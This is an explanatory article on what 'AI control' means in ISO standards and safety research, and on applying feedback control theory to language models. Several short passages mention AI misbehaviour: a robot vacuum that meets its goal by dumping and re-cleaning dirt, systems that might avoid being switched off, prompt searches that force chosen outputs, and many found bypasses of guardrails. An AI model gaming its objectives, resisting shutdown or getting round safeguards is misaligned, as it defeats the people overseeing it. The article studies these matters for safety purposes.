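# The broad definition of AI control

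## What the broad definition says

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) use "control" in several senses, and researchers who write about "AI control" have added more. Some researchers use a broad definition, which covers any mechanism that keeps an AI system safe, reliable and robust, whether it acts on the training data, the finished program or the people who run it. Others reserve the term for measures that should work even if an advanced model acts against them. People can therefore agree on the facts about a safeguard but disagree about whether it counts as AI control. Much of this disagreement comes from older uses of "control" in engineering and management, which the standards have adopted alongside each other.

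### One word in the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published the specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200) in 2024. Clause 5.1 compares the specification's use of "control" with the term's use in related standards.

Control of equipment means acting on a machine so that it does what it should. In TS 8200, controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing that with the expected output and correcting the difference. Control of risk is a management process of repeatedly assessing and reducing risks. An organisation's control of its activities is its ability to influence or restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. TS 8200 adopts only the equipment sense and marks the other two as different, though all three occur in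 standards from the same AI committee.

A warehouse with a driverless forklift can involve all three kinds of control. Software controls equipment when it detects that the forklift is exceeding its set speed and brakes it. A safety manager controls risk by listing the ways the forklift could hit someone, dealing with the worst, and reviewing the list again the next quarter. The company controls its activities as an organisation when it forbids the forklift to enter an aisle while cleaners are working there.

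ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's general vocabulary for AI, defines control more loosely than any of these. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page for one of the committee's working groups, gives the definition as "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives". Braking the forklift and closing the aisle both fit that description. TS 8200 otherwise builds on the terms of 22989, but it uses the engineers' definition of control.

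Risk managers also use "control" as a countable noun. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". ERA's *Control*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the definition with its two notes. According to one, controls include any process, policy, device or practice, as well as other conditions or actions. According to the other, controls may not always have the effect that people intended or assumed. The forklift's speed limiter, the painted line on the floor, the rule about cleaners and the half-day of training for new staff are all controls in this sense. A glossary at the German research organisation Fraunhofer gives "countermeasure" and "safeguard" as the usual synonyms.

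"Control" is also still used in its older sense of being in charge. Fraunhofer's glossary includes a company-law definition, in which control is the possibility of exercising decisive influence on a firm, for example through ownership. ISO 31000 uses the word in both senses. Its noun "control" refers to a single measure, but it also describes risk management as a whole as coordinated activities to "direct and control an organization", a phrase that ERA's *Risk management* reproduces.

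### The definition and its parts

Under the broad definition, AI control is every mechanism whose function is to keep an AI system safe, reliable and robust. The closest older sense of the word is "a control" in risk management. Both senses include devices, rules and habits, and neither requires a feedback loop or is limited to a particular stage of a system's life. But ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and these can be anyone's, so a measure that protects a company's profits counts as a control. The broad definition covers only three objectives, which are the safety, reliability and robustness of an AI system.

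Under the broad definition, a mechanism need not be machinery. It can be a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a rule that two engineers must approve every change to a model, or the practice of removing certain texts from the training data before training starts. Each qualifies because of its function, which ISO/IEC define as a "defined objective or characteristic action" of a system or component. A function can therefore be either what a thing is for or what it does, and these can differ. For example, a slow network connection might limit how much damage an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions) can do in an hour, even though nobody installed it for that purpose. Similarly, a company might give its staff an override switch that an intruder learns to use. *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI safety requires controllability, warns of this kind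 of problem, saying that poorly governed override mechanisms may create new risks.

If control is defined by purpose, the switch counts and the slow connection does not, but defining it by effect may reverse both answers. Purpose is the more workable test because people know why they installed a safeguard long before they know how well it works. Under a definition by effect, a safeguard that failed also could not be called a control. ISO 31000 has elements of both definitions, since it includes "conditions" that modify risk, which need no designer, while its second note refers to an intended effect that may not occur.

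It is harder to say how much the definition requires. Related definitions often use "ensure" where this one uses "keep", and "ensure" can mean either guaranteeing an outcome or only making a bad one less likely. Let *p* be the probability that a system does unacceptable harm over a stated period without a given mechanism, and *q* the probability with it. A guarantee requires *q* = 0. The weakest reading requires only *q* < *p*. An intermediate reading requires *q* to be below some limit that people will tolerate.

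Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) support the strong reading in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where they call for AI that is "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". But their account of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system has some property, shows how much any such guarantee leaves open. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system may disappoint because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. They illustrate the second failure with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will meet this requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Further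 proof cannot solve this problem, because nobody has defined "desirable" in a form that a theorem could use.

Managers claim less for control. The State of Tennessee's *Key ERM Terms & Definitions*, a glossary of enterprise risk management, describes a control activity as a process designed to give "reasonable assurance" that an organisation will achieve its objectives. This weaker standard suits the present state of AI fairly well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, looks ahead to numerical bounds on the likelihood of certain behaviours, comparable to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But it says that present methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable ones. It also cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways around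 the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production.

A definition that required guarantees would therefore exclude nearly every safeguard now used on frontier systems. The weak reading, however, admits measures that hardly matter. For example, a warning label that lowers *p* by a thousandth of its value satisfies *q* < *p*. It makes sense to apply the two weaker readings at different levels. A single mechanism need only be intended to lower the probability of harm, while all the safeguards together must keep that probability within the tolerable limit. Claiming that a system is "under control" means claiming that they meet this limit, which requires far more evidence than a list of safeguards.

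The last ambiguous word is "system". The ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary (2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives. This definition does not specify which components belong to the system. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes the AI model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. TS 8200 includes a broader concept from systems engineering, the "complete system", which covers facilities, documentation, services and the personnel who operate it.

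Whether a safeguard counts as external control or as part of the system's design can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. The 2025 Consensus gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter controls the system from outside if the system is only the language model, but it is part of a good design if the system includes the filter. (The caption that makes this point mixes up its area numbers, but the sentence before it makes the meaning clear.) ISO/IEC TS 8200 uses both boundaries. It says that an AI system does not control itself but is controlled by an external agent, and that the AI system and the part that realises its controllability together form a "system of systems". The controlling part is therefore inside the whole but outside the AI system.

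The broad definition avoids this particular trouble, since the filter is a mechanism with the right function whether it is inside or outside the system. But the system's boundary still determines what has to be safe. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language model is when it works as a chatbot, so testing the model by itself may make the agent look safer than it is. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the opposite mistake of judging only the filtered system is possible. Users get the filtered system as long as a company runs the model on its own computers behind its own filter, but a person who has downloaded the model can switch the filter off and use the bare model. For most purposes, "system" in the broad definition should mean the model with its tools, filters and interface,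 in the setting where people use it. Whether the operators also count as part of the system makes little difference to the list of mechanisms, since it includes training the staff either way.

### Safety, reliability and robustness

ISO/IEC 22989 defines two of the three properties. Reliability is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and robustness is the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The Bureau of Indian Standards quotes the same definition of reliability and quantifies it with the reliability level, which measures failure-free operation over a specified period.

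The vocabulary has no entry for safety, as Jeon's matrix shows, although one of its notes lists safety among the characteristics of trustworthiness. Other ISO documents define it in two ways. A 2020 report on trustworthy AI defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a separate vocabulary for information technology in general, defines it as the property that, under defined conditions, a system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. An earlier standard had called safety an "expectation" that a system would behave this way. The change to "property" matters because a system can be unsafe even when everyone expects it to be safe.

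A robot lawnmower is safe if its blades stop the moment a child lifts it. It is reliable if it cuts the same lawn to the same height every Tuesday, as its owner intended. It is robust if it still does so on wet grass, in low sun, with a football on the lawn, or while someone is trying to confuse its sensors. A mower can have one of these properties without the others. One that never starts is very safe but useless, and one that cuts to the millimetre every week but doesn't detect hedgehogs is fully reliable in the ISO sense but unsafe.

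No mower or AI system performs equally well under all circumstances. ISO/IEC seem to have seen this problem, because *Trustworthiness* keeps the definition of robustness from 22989 but replaces "any" with "a variety of". It also has a second definition of reliability, for systems, which adds a given time interval and given conditions. With these changes, all three properties depend on circumstances that somebody has to name. A claim that a mechanism keeps a system safe is incomplete until its author states the conditions, and "robust" means little without a list of the disturbances.

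*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of what AI provably cannot do, gives more mathematical definitions. It defines safety as not leaving a desired set of states, and robustness as staying in that set despite perturbations. In symbols, safety requires that the system's state *x*(*t*) remain in the desired set *D* at every time *t*, and robustness requires the same under every disturbance *w* in some range *W*. On this account robustness looks very much like safety with a disturbance added, whereas the ISO vocabulary treats the two as separate properties.

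The burden then falls on whoever chooses *D*. According to the survey, controlling a system's output is not enough for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves. For example, an owner who can steer the mower perfectly can steer it into the neighbour's flower bed. If control meant only that the machine does as it is told, a well-controlled system could be dangerous. The broad definition rules this out by naming safety as an aim, so control in the broad sense may have to include measures against the system's own users.

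Control is related to alignment and oversight. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Oversight means watching and reviewing a system, with or without the power to intervene immediately. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "supervision" to cover both oversight and control.

### Who uses it, and who only comes close

Few published definitions match the broad one in every part. The closest is in the position paper *Out of Control* (2025), which argues for applying formal control theory, the mathematics of steering dynamic systems, to alignment. It treats AI systems as layered and identifies opportunities for control at every layer. At the hardware layer, control may mean managing heat or scheduling workloads. Training is also a control problem, which involves managing data and steering the optimisation process. Control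 at higher layers includes filters against harmful output, defences against adversarial attack and interventions in a model's internal workings. The top layer covers governance protocols and societal impact assessments. The aim of control at all these layers is "safety, reliability, and alignment".

The match is close but incomplete. The paper has alignment where the broad definition has robustness, though it includes adversarial robustness among the measures. Its top layer also extends beyond the AI system to the institutions around it. The motive differs too. The paper uses "control" this broadly in order to apply a particular body of mathematics, so its breadth depends on whether scheduling, training and governance really are problems of the same mathematical kind. The broad definition doesn't depend on this, because it groups the same measures by purpose alone, but it is less useful to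 an engineer who wants to know how any of them works.

An older agenda covers much of the same ground under another name. Russell and colleagues drew on a 2015 conference for a programme that became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They divide the computer science of the subject according to the ways in which a system can fail to perform as desired:

- Verification asks how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
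- Validity asks how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security is about preventing deliberate manipulation by people without authority.
- Control is about meaningful human control over a system once it has begun to operate. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Together, these four parts come close to AI control on the broad definition, but Russell and colleagues call the whole "robustness research" and reserve "control" for the last part. Their robustness therefore includes control, whereas robustness on the broad definition is one of three things that control should secure. Their short-term examples of control are modest: vehicles and weapons, the handover between automated navigation and a human driver, and which decisions in a mixed team most deserve a person's judgement.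 In the long term, they add systems that might avoid being switched off because a switched-off system cannot finish its task. They assign one measure against badly behaved AI, building "containers" for systems that could do harm in a freer setting, to security rather than control.

In a paper on the challenges of AI, the chip designer Arm treats controllability as one of the areas to examine when judging whether an AI technology is safe. Arm uses the word to mean preventing system failures (reliability) and ensuring that outcomes are as intended (predictability). It expressly sets aside the general sense of being able to control and contain an AI system. Predictability includes limiting an AI component's output so that the rest of a product can depend on it, and checking whether equivalent inputs produce the same reaction. The sources of unreliability include bad data and differences between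 the development environment and the environment of use, which would fall under robustness in the ISO vocabulary.

Arm comes close to the broad definition on reliability and touches on robustness, but it makes controllability a part of safety, the reverse of the broad definition, and handles security separately. Its use of "controllability" is also far from the ISO meaning, which is a property that lets a human or other outside agent intervene in a system's functioning. *Position* stays closer to the ISO meaning. It is about whether advanced agents "remain governable at runtime", that is, while they are operating. Work on governability in this sense counts as AI control on the broad definition, which also covers much that happens before an agent first runs.

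Both editions of the Singapore Consensus make this limit in time explicit. Their shared glossary entry defines control as monitoring a system once it exists and intervening when necessary, often through feedback, so that it does what people want. Each edition separates control from risk assessment and from development, which covers designing a system and verifying that it works as its designers specified. The 2025 edition says that people make a system behave as desired both by how they design it and by how they control it afterwards. The broad definition counts both as control, so it covers roughly the same ground as the Consensus as a whole, while the chapter on control covers only part of it. The contributors define these terms for use in their own document and do not claim that others should adopt them.

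The contents of that portion have changed within a year. The 2025 edition had three parts under control: monitoring and intervention for AI systems, monitoring of the wider ecosystem around them, and research on societal resilience, meaning the capacity of economic, security and other institutions to adapt to AI and to recover from accidents and misuse. Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the chapter the same way in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. In the 2026 edition, societal resilience became a separate, fourth pillar. The stated reason is that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough. Ecosystem monitoring also moved to the new pillar, as did user monitoring, which the 2025 edition had included among the conventional tools of control.

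By the broad definition, the 2025 chapter was both too narrow and too wide. It left out everything that happens in development, and it included measures that do not act on an AI system. For example, hardening a hospital's computers against AI-aided attacks protects the hospital but does not make the AI any safer. The 2026 edition moved most of these measures out. It also moved out monitoring for users who are trying to misuse a chatbot, which lets the provider cut them off. The broad definition would keep that monitoring because it helps prevent the system from doing harm.

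The restriction to the time after development remains, and it can be hard to apply. ISO/IEC 22989 defines continuous learning as the incremental training of an AI system during its operation. Suppose a company notices that its deployed model has begun to give bad medical advice, then retrains and redeploys it. The company has monitored a finished system and intervened, which is control by the Singapore glossary, but it has also trained a model, which is development. ISO/IEC TS 8200 has no such restriction, because it allows controllability to be designed and implemented at every stage of a system's life. On the broad definition, all of the company's work counts as control, and so would the same training before the model's release.

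## Control as feedback and correction

In engineering, control means measuring what a running system does, comparing that with what it should do, and correcting the difference. The broad definition doesn't specify how control works. Engineers have well-developed mathematics that lets them show in advance whether a correction will settle, how far from the target it will settle, and when no correction can succeed. Researchers have begun to apply this mathematics to language models. It carries over best to goals that can be quantified, such as the length of a text, and worst to goals like harmlessness.

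### Measure, compare, correct

Suppose a thermostat reads 17 degrees in a room that should be at 20. It switches the heating on, and a minute later it reads the temperature again. The temperature is the system's state, meaning the numbers needed now to predict what the system will do next. The gap of three degrees is the error, the heat is the input, and a draught from an open window is a disturbance. The loop is closed because the heating affects the next reading. A heater on a timer runs open-loop because it comes on at six every morning, however warm the room is. It works well as long as whoever set it predicted the weather correctly, whereas the thermostat needs no prediction and compensates for the draught by responding to the measured temperature, without detecting that the window is open.

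A system with a single number as its state is enough to show what feedback can and cannot do:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w

Here *x* is the distance from the target, which is 0, *u* is the correction and *w* is a constant disturbance. Without correction, the factor 1.2 makes any deviation grow by a fifth at every step. With *w* = 1 and *x*(0) = 0, the uncorrected *x* takes the values 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, growing without limit.

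A controller now measures *x* at each step and applies the correction *u* = −0.7*x*. The equation becomes *x*(t+1) = 0.5*x*(t) + 1, and the state runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and settles at 2. Feedback has stabilized the system but has not brought it to the target of 0. At *x* = 2 the correction is −1.4, which exactly cancels the growth of 0.4 and the disturbance of 1. At *x* = 0 the correction would be zero, and the disturbance would push the state away again. A correction proportional to the error can therefore cancel a constant disturbance only if some error remains, which engineers call the steady-state error.

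A stronger correction helps only up to a point. With *u* = −*kx*, the state settles at 1/(*k* − 0.2) if *k* is between 0.2 and 2.2. Just below 2.2, it still settles about 0.5 away from 0, and above 2.2 each correction overshoots by more than the last. The usual fix is to make the correction depend on past errors too. If the controller applies −0.7*x* minus a tenth of the sum of all earlier values of *x*, the state climbs to 1.65, falls, dips slightly below 0 and then settles at 0. By then the sum is 10, so it contributes a constant correction of −1, which cancels the disturbance.

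The timing of a correction matters as much as its strength. With *k* = 1.2 and an up-to-date measurement, the state settles at 1. If the measurement is one step old, the same controller makes the state swing back and forth more and more widely.

Real corrections are also limited in size, as a car's brakes have a maximum force. Suppose there is no disturbance and the controller can change the state by at most 1 per step. From 4, the state grows to 4.8 and the full correction brings it down to 3.8, so the deviation shrinks. From 6, it grows to 7.2 and the full correction only brings it down to 6.2. The boundary is at 5, where the growth in one step equals the largest correction. Beyond it, no permitted correction can bring the system back, however accurate the measurements are. A steady disturbance of 0.5 in the direction of the deviation halves the boundary to 2.5, and with a disturbance of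 1 even the smallest positive deviation grows.

Engineers call a feedback loop locally stable if it recovers from small disturbances. Such a loop may pass every test with small disturbances and still fail after a large one, so a record of successful corrections means little unless one knows how far the system had strayed. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), the first Bode Lecture, is about the fundamental limits of control.

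### Kalman's two tests

Before designing a controller, an engineer can use two tests from Rudolf Kalman to check whether control is possible. The tests apply to linear systems of the form *x*(t+1) = *Ax*(t) + *Bu*(t), with sensor readings *y*(t) = *Cx*(t). The state *x* is now a list of *n* numbers. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes without input, *B* describes how the inputs *u* affect the state, and *C* describes what the sensors measure.

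A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other within *n* steps. This is possible exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, meaning its columns point in *n* independent directions. The system is observable if anyone who knows the inputs can work out its full state from *n* successive readings, even if no sensor measures all of it. This is possible exactly when the matrix with the rows *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

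A forklift in a straight aisle passes both tests. Its state is its position and speed. At each step, the position changes by the speed, and the speed changes by the driver's input. With semicolons between rows, *A* = [1 1; 0 1] and *B* = [0; 1], so *AB* = [1; 1]. The columns *B* and *AB* are independent, so the rank is 2. To move the forklift from rest at 0 metres to rest at 3 metres, the driver applies +3 and then −3. If the only sensor measures position, then *C* = [1 0] and *CA* = [1 1], which again gives rank 2. The speed can be calculated as the difference between two successive position readings.

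Two forklifts driven by a single remote control fail the controllability test. The state is their two positions, and every command moves both by the same amount. Here *A* is the identity matrix and *B* = [1; 1], so *AB* equals *B* and the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. The operator can put either forklift anywhere, but if one starts two metres ahead, it stays two metres ahead. If the only sensor reports the sum of the two positions, the system also fails the observability test, because *C* = [1 1], *CA* equals *C* and the rank is again 1. A sum of 10 could mean 5 and 5 or 2 and 8, and further readings cannot distinguish these cases.

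Both tests assume that the model is accurate and that inputs can be any size. The one-number system above passes the controllability test, but it can't return from 6 when corrections are capped.

### The ISO framework

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, describes control in a similar way but without the matrices. It defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control. The controller acts at a control point, a part of the system's interface such as a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The specification deliberately leaves open who or what should be in charge. But its premise is that an AI system does not control itself, so control in this sense includes a separate program checking a chatbot's answer and ordering a rewrite, but not the chatbot rereading its own answer and fixing a mistake.

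Much of the framework concerns transfers of control, in which one agent releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The new controller need not use them for the transfer to be complete, so a driver who takes the wheel from an automated system has control before turning it. Either agent may be uncertain during the transfer, and designers should reduce this uncertainty. The cost of control includes the time, energy and material used, as well as effects on the surroundings. For example, stopping a forklift abruptly may take only a second but tip its load onto the floor.

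According to ISO/IEC, a controllable system must represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and must accept and execute instructions that change that state. These conditions resemble observability and controllability in control theory, but they are looser. Instructions must have an effect, but they need not be able to bring the system to every possible state.

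The specification also advises designers to divide a system's continuous parameters into a limited number of distinct states. Each state should be meaningful for the system's business purpose, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified staff (in logs, for example), and be reachable through defined operations. For a forklift, "parked", "driving" and "charging" easily meet these criteria. Listing such states is much harder for a language model, where the most useful state to log would be something like "about to give dangerous advice".

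A safe state neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain. The worst unsafe state is the "out of control state", in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Possible causes include a broken connection, a defect, a lack of resources and a security problem.

This definition does not cover the failure in the numerical example. At *x* = 6 the system reports its state correctly and carries out every permitted instruction, so it is not in an out of control state, even though its deviation grows at every step. It is in an unsafe state as the specification defines one, because unwanted consequences follow. An operator who checks only whether the stop button responds could fail to notice that the state is unsafe.

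### The state of a language model

*Taming AI Bots*, *What's the Magic Word?* and later work treat a language model as a system with states, inputs and outputs. The simplest candidate for the state is the text itself. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the last *c* tokens, or word pieces, that the model can take into account. At every step the model adds a new token to this window and the oldest one drops out. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, also describes attempts to analyse models' internal representations by their controllability and observability.

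Under this definition, observability is almost trivial. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the model is deterministic, an observer can reconstruct the whole state after *c* steps of output, because by then the context window contains only that output. But if the provider adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not see, different internal histories can produce the same visible text, and only the provider can tell them apart. Even full observability in this sense is modest, because someone with the text and the model's parameters can calculate every internal activation and still have no idea what the activations mean for the next answer.

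Controllability is harder to define. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to reach it within a limited number of steps. Such a model could be led to any harmful sentence as well as any helpful one. A safety engineer instead wants a model that users can steer freely among acceptable outputs but that nobody can steer to unacceptable ones.

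It is difficult to show that no prompt can make a model produce a given output. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes a search for short prompts that would make a given token the model's next output. The search started from Wikipedia passages and used models including Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b. The results suggest that measures of likelihood cannot rule out an output, since a token that the model rates as very improbable after the original passage may still become its output when a few well-chosen tokens are added.

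### The case for formal methods

*Out of Control*, the 2025 position paper discussed in the previous section, makes the most general argument for using this mathematics on AI. It says that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise or compare. Control theory would require researchers to state their model of the system, their assumptions about noise and the conditions under which a guarantee holds.

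*Out of Control* illustrates this with two coupled layers. In the first, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, *w*, while training adds random noise: *w*(t+1) = *w*(t) − *u*(t) + noise. In the second, a score *y* for some behaviour, such as toxicity, is a weighted sum of the parameters, with known weights *c*, plus noise: *y*(t) = *c*ᵀ*w*(t) + noise. The aim is to keep *y* near a target. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden states from noisy readings, estimates the parameters from the score. A second calculation then finds the correction that best balances the remaining error against the size of the intervention. The paper concludes that the estimator and the controller are jointly optimal.

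This example fails Kalman's observability test if the model has more than one parameter. As with the two forklifts, *A* is the identity matrix and there is only one sensor, so the observability matrix has rank 1 however many parameters the model has. One toxicity score therefore can't determine thousands of parameters. If the training noise affects all of them independently, the uncertainty about most of them grows without limit, and the steady filter in the example does not exist. Developers may still be able to steer the score, and they can read the parameters directly from memory. But the example works as described only if the model has one parameter or the noise is of a very special kind.

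In a way this supports the paper's general position, because a formal model made it possible to find the mistake with a standard test in a few lines. It also shows how much the toy model leaves out, since no real toxicity score is a fixed linear function of the parameters. *Out of Control* anticipates the objection that frontier models are too large and too nonlinear. It answers that stochastic and robust control were made for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. It is less convincing on objectives. Critics point out that an AI system may exploit any formal target, as in the robot vacuum cleaner example. The paper replies that this affects every method based on optimisation and that control theory can plan for worst cases, but someone still has to specify what counts as bad.

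Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, start with the more limited task of stating exactly what a system should withstand. They define robustness relative to circumstances specified beforehand. The developer lists the factors that should make no difference, such as sensor noise or drift, and gives each a lower and an upper bound. The system is robust if the statistical relation between its inputs and outputs, P(Y|X), is the same for any two combinations of factors within those bounds. This solves the problem with "any circumstances" in the ISO vocabulary and leaves a written record of the developer's assumptions.

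Robustness of this kind isn't enough, because a system that ignored everything would satisfy it. Ullrich and colleagues therefore add sensitivity, which requires the relation to change by a specified amount when certain other factors change. For example, a self-driving car's decisions should be robust to slight sensor noise but sensitive to a small change in the behaviour of a child on the pavement. For systems with an internal memory, they also define stability, which requires that the change in P(Y|X) from one step to the next never increase after a disturbance.

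The stability condition is weaker than its name suggests. A system whose behaviour kept drifting at a constant rate would satisfy it, and a system that settled could settle on bad behaviour, just as the numerical system settled at 2 instead of 0. The robustness condition is too strict to verify, because no test on finite data can establish that two distributions are exactly equal. In practice, a developer would have to choose a tolerance, as ISO/IEC TS 8200 does in its definition of a stable state.

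Ullrich and colleagues also point out a difference between the two fields that remains under any definition. A controller exists to influence a process, and its designers choose its inputs for that purpose. An AI system usually performs a task in an environment that acts on it, and many of the changes it encounters were not chosen by anyone.

### Steering a model from inside

Feedback control requires a measurable quantity, and a model's internal activations provide many. In *Controllable AI and the power of local knowledge* (Scallan, 2026), Carmen Amo Alonso, a control theorist who works on language models, says that one can treat the computation from layer to layer as a trajectory, detect undesirable behaviour early on it and intervene before the output appears. Activation steering works somewhat like this. Researchers calculate the difference between a model's average activations on two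 sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. This difference gives a direction, and they shift the activations along it while the model runs.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) show in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that several popular versions of this method are equivalent to proportional control, with layers in place of time steps. Like the correction −0.7*x*, they therefore leave a steady-state error when a disturbance persists. In the team's tests on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, the error under proportional steering shrank and then levelled off above zero. Adding a term for accumulated error removed the plateau but caused a large overshoot, and a third term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, reduced the overshoot.

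Whether this is really feedback is open to dispute. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that the method calculates its corrections in advance from sample prompts. Like the heater on a timer, it does not respond to what the model is doing on the present prompt, so they class it as effectively open-loop. Their own method measures the strength of a feature at each layer, subtracts it from a target and applies a correction in proportion to the difference:

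u = (β* − vᵀz) K v

Here *z* is the current activation, *v* the direction of the feature, β* the target strength and *K* a matrix that determines how the correction is spread over the activations. Calculating *K* requires a linear model of each layer, but the layers of a language model are not linear. Skifstad and colleagues found that linear approximations to a layer at different activations are very similar, so one approximation per layer, calculated beforehand, can be used for many prompts. They also derived limits on how far the measured strength can deviate from its target.

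Those limits apply to the measured feature, not to the harm people want to prevent. If *v* captures toxicity only roughly, the controller will hold the wrong quantity steady. A thermostat next to a radiator has the same problem, and better feedback does not solve it.

### How controllable are generative models?

The most direct measurements come from Apple's *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), which treats a conversation as a control process. The model is the system, the user's prompts are the inputs, and some measurable property of the answer is the output. *GenCtrl* measures which values of that property a user can reach, and from how many openings of the conversation. A value belongs to the controllable set if it can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of the openings. In the experiment on formality, α was 0.1, so a value had to be reachable from at least 90 percent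 of openings.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the method relies on sampling. It divides the possible outputs into *N* bins and ignores any bin that random prompts would hit with a probability below *p*. To find all the remaining bins from one opening with confidence 1 − δ, it needs at least

m = max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples. With ten bins, *p* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 51. The method repeats this for many openings and keeps the values that all of them reached. It needs no knowledge of how the model works inside.

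In the formality experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate model scored each story, and the user's next message gave both the requested score and the actual one. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, making the next story too formal after feedback that the last one was too informal.

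Even a model that can reach every value may not deliver the one the user asked for. Qwen3-4B did fairly well at both when it had examples, with a median error of 0.09. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, larger models could reach a wider range of values. But even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random answers. A user could get any level of formality from such a model but would have to find by trial and error which request produces it.

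Image models had similar trouble with counting. The researchers asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, in 80 categories. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, though it produced more objects when asked for more. Control over object position was worse, and colour saturation was not controllable at all.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the prompt. Their evidence supports this for the small models they tested, but larger models did better, so the scores should not be applied to today's strongest systems. The guarantees also hold only for the chosen distribution of prompts. If no harmful outputs appear in the sample, this shows that ordinary prompts rarely produce them, but an attacker looks for the rare prompts that the method discards. *What's the Magic Word?* suggests that such prompts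 are often short.

### When the model makes the corrections

In many applications the roles are reversed, so that the thing under control is a draft or a piece of code, an outside program measures it, and the language model corrects it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this when the measurement is perfect. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count, required words in certain positions or banned words. After each draft the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all. There were three types of task, with 480 tasks of each type.

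Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0 percent. Size explained only part of the range. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8 percent of cases, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, succeeded in 56.0 percent. Better first drafts did not explain Llama's advantage, since it led the other small models by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points when they all revised identical drafts to an exact length.

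The difference lay in how models turned a stated error into an edit. Jiang and colleagues held a text fixed, varied the number of words they told the model to add or remove, and recorded the actual change. This gives each model a response curve, much like the factor *k* in the numerical example. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when told to shorten and to add too little when told to lengthen. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20. Its *k* was zero in that range, so even perfect feedback had no effect.

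Depending on the type of task, between 79 and 90 percent of failed attempts also included an exact repeat of an earlier draft. Deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its list of errors made two of the models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to break out of the repetition, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect of the instruction. Texts converged when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, but not when the same model repeatedly negated it.

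Jiang and colleagues conclude that exact feedback "provides observability, not control". This is right for most of the models they tested, but the two strongest almost always completed the tasks, so capable models seem able to overcome this weakness on tasks like these. The tasks are also unusually favourable, because a program can count words without error. No program can list every remaining fault in a piece of legal advice, so even a capable model may correct every fault listed and leave the most serious one in place.

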